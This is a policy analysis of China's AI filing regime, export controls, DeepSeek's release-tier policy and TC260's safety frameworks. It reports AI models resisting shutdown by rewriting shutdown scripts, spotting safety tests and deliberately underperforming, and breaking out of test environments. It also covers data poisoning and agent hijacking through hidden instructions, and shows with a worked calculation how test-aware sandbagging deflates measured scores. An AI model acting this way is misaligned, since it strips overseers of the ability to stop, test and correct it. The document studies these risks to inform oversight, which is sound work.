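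The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, has results closer to what Chinese users encounter. In early 2026 it tested AI agents that run on devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. CAICT doesn't name the products, so outsiders can't check which had gone through the filing process.

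The agents scored well on content, which the filing rewards, but had trouble with tasks. This suggests that what models learn about acceptable speech doesn't carry over well to their actions, which is a reason to doubt that the filing indirectly protects against loss of control.

In its later round, Shanghai AI Laboratory found that contaminating just 1 to 5 percent of a model's data could be enough to make the model dishonest in unrelated areas. The filing standard lets up to 4 percent of a sample of filtered training data fail inspection. The two percentages measure different things, because inspectors look for illegal and unhealthy content rather than misleading data. But this also means that a small amount of misleading data could pass inspection.

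GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in Irregular's tests. GLM-5.2 looked better on a related problem, agent hijacking, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or document to divert an AI agent from its task. None of the public attacks CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded, but attacks tailored to it succeeded sooner than tailored attacks on closed American models did. In the September 2025 round, agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow hidden instructions.

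Good results on any of these tests may overstate how safe a model is. Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could detect when they were being tested (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). In one case, V4 Pro's reasoning stated that the scenario was probably fictional. Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within months, according to Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*. A model that behaves better during tests would mislead provincial examiners as easily as foreign laboratories.

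### What else could explain the results

Even a large difference in safety between Chinese and American models wouldn't show that filing caused it, because the two groups differ in many other ways.

A weak model can look safe because it lacks the capability to help with harmful tasks. As it improves, its measured risk rises even if it refuses just as often. Anyone comparing a 2024 model with a 2026 one could therefore wrongly conclude that filing had made models more dangerous.

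Some companies spend far more on safety than others, for reasons unrelated to the filing. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021. It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only nine had a published result by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests privately, and officials may have seen some of them.

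Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that China's DeepSeek and Alibaba ignored a safety survey by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, as did America's xAI and France's Mistral. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks to complete security assessments. If GLM models turn out safer than DeepSeek's, choices like these could be the reason.

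Both evaluators have some interest in what they find. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which wants American AI to win. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". Shanghai AI Laboratory is state-backed, and its director chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, so it has some interest in China's approach looking sound.

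These interests are a reason to check the methods, but they don't make the results wrong. CAISI reproduced some of the developers' own benchmark scores to make sure it was running their models properly, and it reported GLM-5.2's good results along with the bad. Japan's institute, which has less at stake in the rivalry, also found a sharp rise in GLM-5.3's hacking ability. Neutral evaluators have provided less support for the safeguard comparisons with American models.

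There is no good group of unfiled models to compare with the filed ones. The ideal comparison would be a similar Chinese model that never went through the filing, but nearly all leading developers run public chatbots and so have had to file. Universities have unfiled models, but these tend to be smaller, and nobody has much reason to attack them. Models from before August 2023 were not subject to the generative AI filing, but they are too old to provide much evidence about present dangers.

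American models show that a developer can build stronger safeguards without a Chinese filing, but they don't show what DeepSeek's models would have been like without one.

### How to test the effect of filing

A better study would compare the same model before and after the review. A company could save the version it first submits and make two copies, retraining one until officials accept it and giving the other the same amount of extra training on ordinary data, with no requests from officials. The second copy is necessary because a few more months of work might improve a model's safeguards even without a review.

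Specialists would then test both copies, with and without the company's filters, in Chinese and English. They wouldn't know which copy was which, and the company wouldn't see the questions in advance. They would separately score what the model can do, whether it refuses dangerous requests, and how it behaves as an agent. They would also ask some political questions as a check. If the two copies answered even those the same way, the review probably changed this model very little.

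The number of questions matters a great deal. Say the reviewed copy helps with 30 percent of dangerous requests and the other copy with 34 percent. The estimated effect is 4 percentage points. With 500 independent requests to each copy, the standard error of that difference is about 3 points:

√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 500 + 0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.029

A gap of 4 points could easily be chance. With 5,000 requests each, the standard error would fall to about 0.9 points, and the same gap would be convincing. The result would still apply to only one model, so the researchers would have to repeat the study with perhaps 20 companies before drawing conclusions about filing in general.

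This design starts its comparison at submission, so it would still miss the work that companies probably do beforehand to prepare a model for review. The CAC could measure that effect with an experiment. Well before submission, it could tell a randomly chosen half of applicants that their review will include questions about weapons and tests of the model as an agent. If that half then submitted models with stronger safeguards than the rest, the announcement would be the likely cause.

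A researcher in China could already send the same dangerous requests to a company's filed chatbot, its foreign interface and a model run from its downloaded weights. Comparing the responses would show how much protection the Chinese service adds, but not whether the company added it for the filing or would have done so anyway.

Only companies and officials can fully compare the first version of a model that a company submits with the last, because outsiders never see the first. Much of what they need already exists, since companies give officials unfiltered test accounts and resubmit their models after corrections. They would mainly have to keep the first version running long enough for specialists to test it alongside the last.

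## Models the review does not reach, and what covers them instead

A company has to submit a model to the CAC only if it wants to offer the model to the public in mainland China. Five kinds of cases therefore fall wholly or partly outside the review, and some involve more dangerous models than the ones officials test.

| Case | Position under the filing rules | How settled |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | Outside, because there is no public service yet | Clear from Article 2 of the Interim Measures |
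| Model used only inside its developer | Outside | Clear from Article 2 |
| Product for business customers | Outside if the public can't use it | Unclear at the edges, because the rules don't define "the public" |
| Service sold only abroad | Outside | Fairly clear, because Article 2 covers only the mainland public |
| Published weights that others run | Publication itself needs no filing, but a public service in China built on the weights does need a filing or registration | Unclear, because the Interim Measures don't mention publishing weights |

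### Models in training or inside a company

Suppose a laboratory finishes training its strongest model in January, applies to file it in March and gets a filing number in July. Its engineers can use the model from January. They may also give it access to the company's code and computing clusters, which no public chatbot gets.

The main frontier risk at this stage is loss of control. If an agent built on the model copied itself to another server in February, no official would have seen the model yet. The danger grows if the model helps to develop its successor. 程 (2026) warns in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, an article for a Chinese technology outlet, that abilities might then improve too fast for people to restrain them. Theft is another risk, since a stolen copy is just as useful to a hacker whether or not the developer has released the model.

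American developers have begun to act on risks at this stage. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that OpenAI paused the training of internal models to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January to work on safeguards. A Chinese laboratory could do the same, but the filing rules wouldn't require it to tell anyone if it found a reason to pause and carried on anyway.

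### Products for businesses and for foreigners

A power company might buy an AI agent to maintain its network. Only the company's engineers would use the agent, so the supplier probably doesn't need the generative AI filing, although it may have to complete the much easier algorithm filing. But the agent can change settings on real equipment, so an attacker who hijacked it with instructions hidden in an email could do far more damage than a public chatbot could by giving a bad answer.

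The difficult legal cases are products sold to so many businesses that they are nearly public, such as a programming interface open to any developer with a bank card. The full filing may apply to some of these, but the CAC doesn't seem to have said which. A cautious company will file anyway, especially if it also runs a chatbot.

The review doesn't cover services sold only abroad, so a Chinese company can offer foreigners a hacking assistant that it has never shown to the CAC. The misuse risk is the same as it would be at home. The export controls that China proposed in October 2026 wouldn't close this gap. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, explained that the controls don't cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface. Any safety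 review would have to come from the customers' own governments.

### What filing covers when the weights are public

Most leading Chinese developers both run a chatbot and publish model weights. They have to file the chatbot, so officials can test a version of the model. If officials use the account without extra moderation, they see something close to the model that the public will download.

But the filing number is assigned to the service. The procedure doesn't require a developer to wait for the number before uploading the weights, and a developer with no chatbot in China could publish them without filing. Examiners also have no stated duty to test what other people can do with the weights, such as training away the refusals or connecting the model to hacking tools.

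Missing filters can greatly change how a model behaves. In late November, Concordia AI published an evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 that DeepSeek had commissioned. A DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the provider's guardrails and 12 percent with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). An official who tested only the finished chatbot would have seen the lower figure.

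The rules cover a company that uses someone else's weights to build a service for the mainland public. But a fraud gang running the model on its own machines won't apply for review, and a company in Brazil isn't required to.

### Why a correction comes too late

The duty to correct a model after it produces illegal output depends on the provider still being able to change it. The duty works well for a chatbot, because every user gets the new version as soon as the provider installs it.

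Suppose instead that a company publishes a model's weights on Monday, and on Friday officials discover that the model gives useful help with making a nerve agent. The company can block such questions on its own chatbot that evening and upload a retrained version a few weeks later. Officials can also order Chinese websites to delete the original. These steps don't affect the copies people have already downloaded, some of which are on foreign sites or private computers. Most users will eventually switch to the new version, but someone who wants to make a nerve agent has good reason to keep the old one.

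DeepSeek releases its weights mainly under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, alter and redistribute them with almost no conditions, so the license doesn't prevent misuse. Even a strict license would do little to stop someone planning a crime.

Review of open-weight models is therefore effective only if it finishes before the weights are published. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) similarly concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

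### How Chinese analysts weigh openness

DeepSeek's risk policy, published on 3 December 2026, contains the fullest recent defense of open weights by a Chinese company. DeepSeek argues that open weights speed up research and innovation and let outsiders check how a model behaves. The company says they also let users keep data on their own machines, adapt the model for their own defense and avoid depending on a single provider.

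Chinese developers know some of these benefits from experience, since many of them built their first language models on Llama, Meta's open-weight model, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Beijing also sees open weights as a hedge against American limits on computing power, a way to build up its domestic chip industry and a means of spreading Chinese technical standards to developing countries, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*.

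China's leaders haven't said how much risk they will accept to encourage open source. In July 2026, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage it. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against treating that line as a final decision, because Xi next spoke of risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable. The Interim Measures also place "equal emphasis on development and security".

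By then, some policy analysts thought regulation might soon change because models such as GLM-5.2 were catching up with the best closed models (Shen, 2026, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*). The Jamestown Foundation thinks Beijing may introduce "tiered governance", which would presumably apply stricter rules to riskier models.

Tiers make sense because most of the benefits of open weights don't depend on publishing the most dangerous model. A university can use a model somewhat behind the best to study how models behave, and a hospital can run one on its own servers so that its records stay there. The commercial benefit is harder to keep, since Chinese companies use open weights to compete with stronger American products, and customers may lose interest if the best version stays closed.

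A developer can also reasonably argue that publishing a model adds little risk if people can already download one that is just as dangerous. This argument is strongest for models less capable than those already available and much weaker for the first model that can do something new. Chinese laboratories increasingly make the most capable open models.

### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalog of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Twenty-three of these concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The commerce ministry's text of Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026) contains a draft for public comment and a duty to register that took effect the same day.

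The draft would bar companies from exporting prohibited technologies and require a license to export restricted ones. It lists 14 prohibited and 26 restricted items across all fields. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the prohibited items include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defense, core government work or critical infrastructure. The draft would also prohibit the export of technology for generating malicious code and restrict the export of technology for discovering software vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

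The draft's restriction on model weights depends on technical thresholds in an annex, including computing power and number of parameters. These are convenient because a company knows both figures before it publishes anything. But they are only a rough guide to danger, because a small model trained for hacking might fall below the thresholds and a huge but harmless translation model might exceed them.

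Technology already in the public domain, through open-source release or academic papers, is exempt. A license requirement would achieve nothing for weights that anyone can download, since they cannot be recalled. The controls could therefore matter for an open model only when it is first uploaded.

Companies already have to register before they export any of the listed technologies. The duty applies when a company:

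- transfers ownership of the technology abroad
- licenses someone to use it abroad
- comes under foreign ownership or control, if it owns the technology
- makes some other export that the commerce ministry has told it to register

It also covers exports that were under way on 16 October. A company states the technology's sender, recipient, destination, intended use and expected price.

This list suits a contract between two companies better than an open release, where the recipient could be anyone and the price is zero. The announcement doesn't specify that publishing weights counts as licensing their use abroad, but officials seem to treat it that way. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. This speed suggests that registration is not yet a demanding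 review.

Comments closed on 15 November. The ministries don't seem to have issued a final catalog by early December, and the announcement sets no date for one. The registration duty lasts until the revised catalog takes effect.

### Safety or technology protection

The draft mainly protects Chinese technology. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) quotes officials and experts who describe the draft's purpose as national security and the protection of core technologies. The same list covers solar cell manufacturing, so a technology's inclusion does not imply concern that it will escape human control.

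The scope of the controls also suggests that they are not a safety rule. A safety rule would apply to a dangerous model wherever it was used, but these controls would let a company offer one worldwide as a service and wouldn't stop a criminal in Shanghai from running it at home. Registration also includes the expected price but, as far as the announcement shows, no safety test results.

Some items on the list overlap with frontier risk. The cyber entries concern abilities that attackers want, and the biomedical entries include technology related to disease-causing microbes. A license requirement could also give officials time to ask for safety tests before a company uploads its weights. That would be a better time to test than any point in the filing process, but the commerce ministry would need expert testers as much as the CAC does.

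It is still unclear how the ministries will use the controls. Closed-door talks on restricting foreign access to the best Chinese models began in June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off open models, but isn't doing so. AI Safety in China also concluded that the controls don't mean the end of open weights.

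### Liability after the harm

Courts can deal with some cases that the filing misses. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) covers an opinion in which the Supreme People's Court applied a fault-based approach to generative AI software. Under this approach, a victim must show both that harm occurred and that the provider was at fault. According to the official commentary, the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developers and providers owe relative to users.

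The risk of a lawsuit could give a company a reason to test an agent that never needed a filing, because a court might count the lack of testing as fault. But a victim must trace the harm to a particular company, which is difficult when a stranger has altered a downloaded model. Lawsuits are also of little use for a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

### What companies have promised

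Safety in these gaps therefore depends mostly on the developers. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments arranged by an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, try to break their own models' safeguards and be more open about how their models work. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had gone further that May at a summit in Seoul, where it joined foreign developers in promising to set thresholds for severe risks. The promises were all voluntary, and a company that broke one would mainly damage its reputation.

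More recent steps concern particular models. Z.ai, for example, staged its release of GLM-5.3 by waiting about two weeks before publishing the weights. During such a delay, a company can watch how people misuse its service, and software makers can fix flaws that the model finds. Two weeks is very short for either, and by 22 October anyone could download a model whose safeguards had failed against simple attacks in outside tests.

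Other companies are trying to make the model itself less useful to attackers. AI Safety in China reported in October that Kimi was curbing cyber offense. Alibaba and Tencent have also said they will reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models because of the risks of publishing weights, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). If this works, the protection, unlike a filter, will remain in the published weights. But finding a flaw takes much the same skill whether one wants to repair it or exploit it, so the model also becomes less useful to defenders. Someone with enough data and computing power may also be able to train the ability back in.

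### DeepSeek's risk policy

DeepSeek's 12-page policy of 3 December is the most detailed of these steps. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek will assess what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether safeguards can reduce the danger enough. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, adds that loss of control includes self-replication, deception, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

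DeepSeek approves a hosted service and a release of weights separately. For every model it plans to publish, it will run tests with the service's filters switched off, then place the model in one of three tiers for each risk. A model that is mediocre overall can therefore still be placed in the top tier for hacking, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) points out.

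| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards and approval by the company's ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the frontier models | Proof of an adequate safety margin below the red lines, which the company records internally, and committee approval |

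The red lines follow version 2.0 of the framework by Concordia and Shanghai AI Laboratory. At L2, DeepSeek must also consider a staged release and favor safeguards that still work after publication.

The lowest tier, L1, relies on the argument that another model of the same strength adds little risk, but the baseline for comparison rises as open models improve. If the best open model completes 30 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and each new leader improves on the last by a tenth, the best score after five such releases is about 48 percent (30 × 1.1⁵). A DeepSeek model that scored 45 percent would then be L1 and could skip the red-line analysis, although it would have been well ahead of every open model at the start. DeepSeek says it won't release any model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but a fixed limit for L1 would be a firmer safeguard than that general promise.

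Outsiders can't check much of this. The ethics committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's own teams and includes outside experts only when the company wants them. The safety margin at L3 is recorded internally. But DeepSeek plans to publish a summary of test results with each model, including results from outside tests.

On 4 December, the day after the policy appeared, 观察者网 noticed that DeepSeek had taken it off its website. The outlet gave no reason, and DeepSeek may only have been correcting the document. The filing rules would not stop a company from withdrawing such a policy for good.

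Even if DeepSeek follows its policy fully, the policy covers only some of the gaps. It applies to hosted services and published weights, so it should cover foreign customers as well as Chinese ones. DeepSeek also intends to assess models at key stages of training. But if DeepSeek never releases a model, neither the CAC nor the three tiers would require anyone's approval for that model.

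## Whether frontier risk is entering binding review

Chinese officials and standards experts now describe frontier risk in some detail, but mostly in non-binding documents. Frontier risk could affect a filing only if the CAC put it into a binding rule, a standard that examiners apply, or the unpublished questions that examiners ask.

### Three frameworks in three years

TC260, the committee that wrote the filing standard, has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. Each version groups AI risks and suggests technical and administrative measures against them. TC260 issued version 3.0, although an editor's note in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) attributes it to the Chinese government. A standards committee can't impose duties on companies by itself.

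| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main emphasis | Flaws in the technology and risks in its use | Adds wider social risks, weapons and open-weight models | Adds separate sections on agents and robots |
| Loss of control | Something future AI might cause | Could follow a sudden leap in intelligence | Warning signs reported in existing models |
| Risk grading | None | By three factors | By the same three factors |
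| Binding | No | No | No |

TC260's voluntary *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) covers frontier risks, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* reported at the time. In it, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, calls this China's first explicit scenario of the kind. Shortly before publishing the framework, however, TC260 had dropped its passage on long-term risks from the draft national standard for filing.

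Version 2.0 went much further. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) counts nearly 30 risks in it. TC260 warned that terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that open-weight models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. It advised developers to keep sensitive material about such weapons out of their training data, which the filing standard does not require.

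Version 2.0 also added the principle of "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control" and measures such as circuit breakers for extreme situations. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance, according to China Daily. Version 2.0 did change what TC260 said it wanted to prevent, but it didn't require any company to install a circuit breaker.

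The proposed measures were also uneven. For open-weight models, TC260 recommended little more than better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to those built on it. Sheehan and Singer found this unsatisfying, and such assessment would not stop criminals from deliberately removing a model's safeguards.

### Models that deceive evaluators or resist shutdown

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026. The Chinese text no longer treats loss of control as only a distant possibility. Its section on model risks warns that a model pursuing a task may take system permissions without authorization, get around safeguards, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

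A box in the same section gives examples from industry reports. Some models ordered to shut down altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept running. Others recognized that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done. Still others broke out of an isolated test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores.

TC260 doesn't name the models, but two incidents from that summer were similar to the behavior it describes. In July, OpenAI agents that had escaped their restrictions broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The Straits Times reported that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August.

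TC260 concludes that this behavior makes AI harder to control and interrupt, and makes safety tests less valid. Suppose a model can complete 40 percent of a set of hacking tasks but completes only 5 percent when it knows it is being tested. If it recognizes the test 80 percent of the time, its measured score will be

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%

An examiner with a limit of 20 percent would pass the model, although its real ability is twice that. Adding more tasks of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error. Any future test for frontier risk in the filing process would need ways to detect this underperformance, such as tasks that look like ordinary work or a study of the model's internal activity.

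### Autonomous attacks, self-improvement and agents

TC260 separates two cyber risks in version 3.0. One is that people with little skill can order a complex attack in ordinary language. The other is that an agent with a legitimate task decides on its own to attack a system that blocks it. TC260 warns that in serious cases the second could cause widespread incidents without warning.

A refusal test is a poor check for the second risk because no user has asked for anything harmful. An engineer might tell an agent to finish a software update by midnight, and the agent might break into another team's server to get a missing password. To detect this in advance, testers would have to give the agent a task, tools and an obstacle, then watch what it does. None of the question banks in GB/T 45654 tests a model this way.

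TC260, a committee under the CAC's guidance, writes in the preface that AI already shows signs of improving itself in a self-accelerating way, and that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of this progress will exceed human foresight and control. But self-improvement would happen mostly inside laboratories, which the filing requirement doesn't cover.

The section on agents is more practical. It covers stolen or excessive permissions, misunderstood goals, tampered tools, and false or stolen memories. TC260 also devotes an appendix to managing agent risks. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained the new emphasis by saying that what agents do online can now directly affect the physical world.

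### How the framework grades risk

Versions 2.0 and 3.0 both grade a risk by the AI's level of intelligence, the setting in which people use it and how widely they use it, and countermeasures should match the grade. This grading is a better basis for frontier review than the public-opinion trigger because one factor, the level of intelligence, concerns what the system can do.

The other two factors could still lower a dangerous model's grade. A laboratory's unreleased model may have 200 users, all engineers, and no public application. If regulators averaged the three factors, it could rank below a mediocre chatbot with 50 million users. It would be safer to put any model with a very high ability score in the top grade, regardless of how many people use it or for what.

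Ten days after it released version 2.0, TC260 invited organizations to help draft a formal standard on grading. In April 2026, more than six months later, grading AI applications was still on its list of priorities. The list refers to applications, so the standard may cover where people use AI more than the models themselves.

### How a voluntary framework could gain force

Wen accepts that version 3.0 isn't mandatory but calls it a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. A company that follows it may also earn more trust from customers. Regulators already measure companies against the filing standard, which is also formally voluntary.

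The comparison has limits. GB/T 45654 contains numbers that an official can check, such as a 90 percent pass mark. To assess a model against version 3.0 of the framework, an official would first have to decide how often the model may hide its abilities and how to detect when it does. Until those criteria are written down, two provincial offices could read the same framework and demand quite different things, or nothing.

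Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States would with similar guidance. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry out the framework. The labeling standards in that plan took effect the same year, but labeling was an easy case because the deep synthesis provisions already required it.

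The companion chatbot rules, which followed version 2.0 of the framework within ten months, are better evidence. Loss of control has been in the framework since September 2024, but more than two years later no binding rule requires testing for it.

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argued in 2025 that the CAC had become more cautious about new binding rules and was keeping its influence through TC260's yearly updates. The companion rules are an exception to this caution. If the argument is otherwise right, the frameworks may partly substitute for binding rules, and a longer list of risks in the next framework wouldn't mean that a binding rule was any closer.

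### The new working group

TC260 now has a group that could write the missing tests. On 20 March 2026 it announced WG9, a working group dedicated to AI safety. It is to take over work from a group on emerging technologies that also covered subjects such as quantum computing. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs WG9. The vice-chairs come from the national cybersecurity emergency team (CNCERT), the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, CAICT and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

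At the first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and suggested that countries might recognize each other's test results. The priorities TC260 published four days later were more conventional, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. Besides grading, they were:

- assessing how mature an organization's AI security is
- humanlike companion services
- agent safety
- safety guardrails
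- data security and personal information

The work on agents and guardrails could cover parts of frontier risk, such as whether an agent obeys an order to stop. Biological weapons and deception of evaluators aren't on the list. *AI Safety in China #26* suggested watching for a revised plan of standards, which would show whether the group intends to write tests for them. Even a finished standard might be recommended rather than mandatory.

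### The Cybersecurity Law and the emergency guidelines

The Cybersecurity Law ranks above every other instrument discussed here, and its AI clause has been in force since January 2026, but the clause has little practical effect on frontier risk. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes it as mainly a policy signal that creates no new obligations for developers and doesn't address specific dangers such as the use of AI in cyberattacks. Ministries could later cite the clause as a legal basis for more detailed rules.

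TC260's emergency response guidelines of 22 September 2025 set out how to classify, grade and respond to AI security incidents. They are voluntary and, as Concordia AI noted, don't explicitly address frontier risks. They also deal with incidents only after they happen. A good emergency plan could limit the damage from an agent that attacks a network, but it gives an examiner no reason to hold back the agent beforehand.

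In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued joint guidelines on AI agents. According to The Straits Times, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by agents, while users should keep the final say over agents' decisions. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a risk, and they come closer than any other CAC document described here to imposing a duty to address it. But the article mentions no pass mark or penalty, and guidelines normally rank below departmental rules such as the Interim Measures. A company could tell its examiners that it had improved its controls without showing that they work.

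### Official warnings

Four days before TC260 released version 3.0, AI Safety in China reported that the CAC had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI and biology as risks. The CAC's warning carries more weight than one from a university because the CAC decides which services complete the filing. But the warning creates no duty, and the notice of new filings the CAC published that November mentioned no frontier tests.

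Other official bodies have given the subject less attention. China's 2025 white paper on arms control covered the risks of combining AI with chemicals with both civilian and military uses, but left out other weapons risks and cyber misuse, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The same issue describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

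That ranking is easier to defend for 2025 than for late 2026, now that TC260 itself cites models that disabled their shutdown scripts. It also seems to give likelihood more weight than severity. A 1 percent chance of a disaster that would kill a million people has the same expected death toll as an accident that is certain to kill 10,000, and few governments would call such an accident a medium-to-low priority.

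In July 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the authorities had begun building a safety benchmark for large models to address concerns including data leaks and false answers. These are worth measuring, but an official "safety" benchmark doesn't necessarily measure frontier risk.

### Drafts of an AI law

A comprehensive AI law could make frontier tests compulsory without depending on the filing. Legal scholars have drafted several versions, none of them binding. The best known come from a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) and another centered on the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL). Both groups paid more attention to extreme risks in early 2026.

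The CASS group published ten changes it planned for version 4.0 of its model law. One concerns the "extreme safety risks" of foundation models, the large general models on which companies build other products. It would require developers to monitor and assess risks throughout a model's life, and to take technical measures against catastrophes caused by loss of control or a chain of failures. Another change would extend these duties to agents.

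In an article on research topics for AI law, the CUPL group similarly called for technical safety standards for frontier models, warning systems, emergency procedures and accountability for extreme risks. Some guest experts in this group also helped write the CASS model law, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence of a wide consensus than it appears.

Scholars at Zhejiang University released another draft in October 2026. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) links to coverage of the draft but confirms that China still has no national law devoted to AI.

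Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, two law scholars at Tongji University, made a narrower proposal for a permanent center to assess the risks of open-source AI. It would bring together industry, safety experts and regulators, and sort models into three tiers by their abilities and how widely they could spread. Liao and Zhang didn't think open models urgently needed regulation yet, but warned that a jump in abilities could quickly change this. The center could test weights before a developer publishes them, a step the filing doesn't require.

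### The plan of November 2026

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, presented the government's most recent plan at a press conference on 3 November 2026. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, said China would speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law and establish safety standards and ethical rules covering the whole life cycle of AI.

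The fullest account is in National Business Daily's *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (2026). Wang also promised the following:

- "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can try out products under supervision with more room for error
- regular reviews of the rules, with changes to any that no longer fit
- cooperation between departments, including recognition of each other's regulatory findings
- pressure on companies to disclose safety risks promptly and report incidents and vulnerabilities themselves

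Standards for the whole life cycle could apply to models in training, which the filing doesn't cover. Officials could also learn from incident reports about an agent that misbehaved inside a laboratory. But Wang named no frontier risk, test or threshold, and didn't say whether the standards would be mandatory. Much of Wang's answer was about making compliance cheaper and more predictable.

The plan is for the five-year period ending in 2030, and Wang gave no date for a law. Officials' wording has become slightly firmer. In March, Justice Minister He Rong promised to speed up research on legislation for AI and other fields, whereas Wang spoke of advancing the legislation itself. Still, *AI Safety in China #26* said in the spring that it was unclear whether a comprehensive law would ever appear.

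### Who could run the tests

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that both China and the United States have an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who know most about testing advanced models have little power over companies and the agencies with that power lack the skill. The table compares the main Chinese candidates to run frontier tests if a law or standard required them.

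| Body | Relevant expertise | Authority over a filing |
|---|---|---|
| CAC technical centers | Cybersecurity, data and content; no published frontier tests | None of their own, but the CAC decides the filing |
| CAICT | Tests models and agents; has a benchmark that includes frontier risks | None; it belongs to the industry ministry |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Tests for weapons, cyber and loss-of-control risks | None, though its director leads TC260's working group |
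| China AI Safety and Development Association | None as a tester, although some members test models | None |

The CAC's centers are the closest to the filing. Its Data and Technology Support Center and the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies helped compile version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). CNCERT, also under the CAC, co-issued version 2.0 and warned the public in 2026 about attacks on OpenClaw, a popular AI agent.

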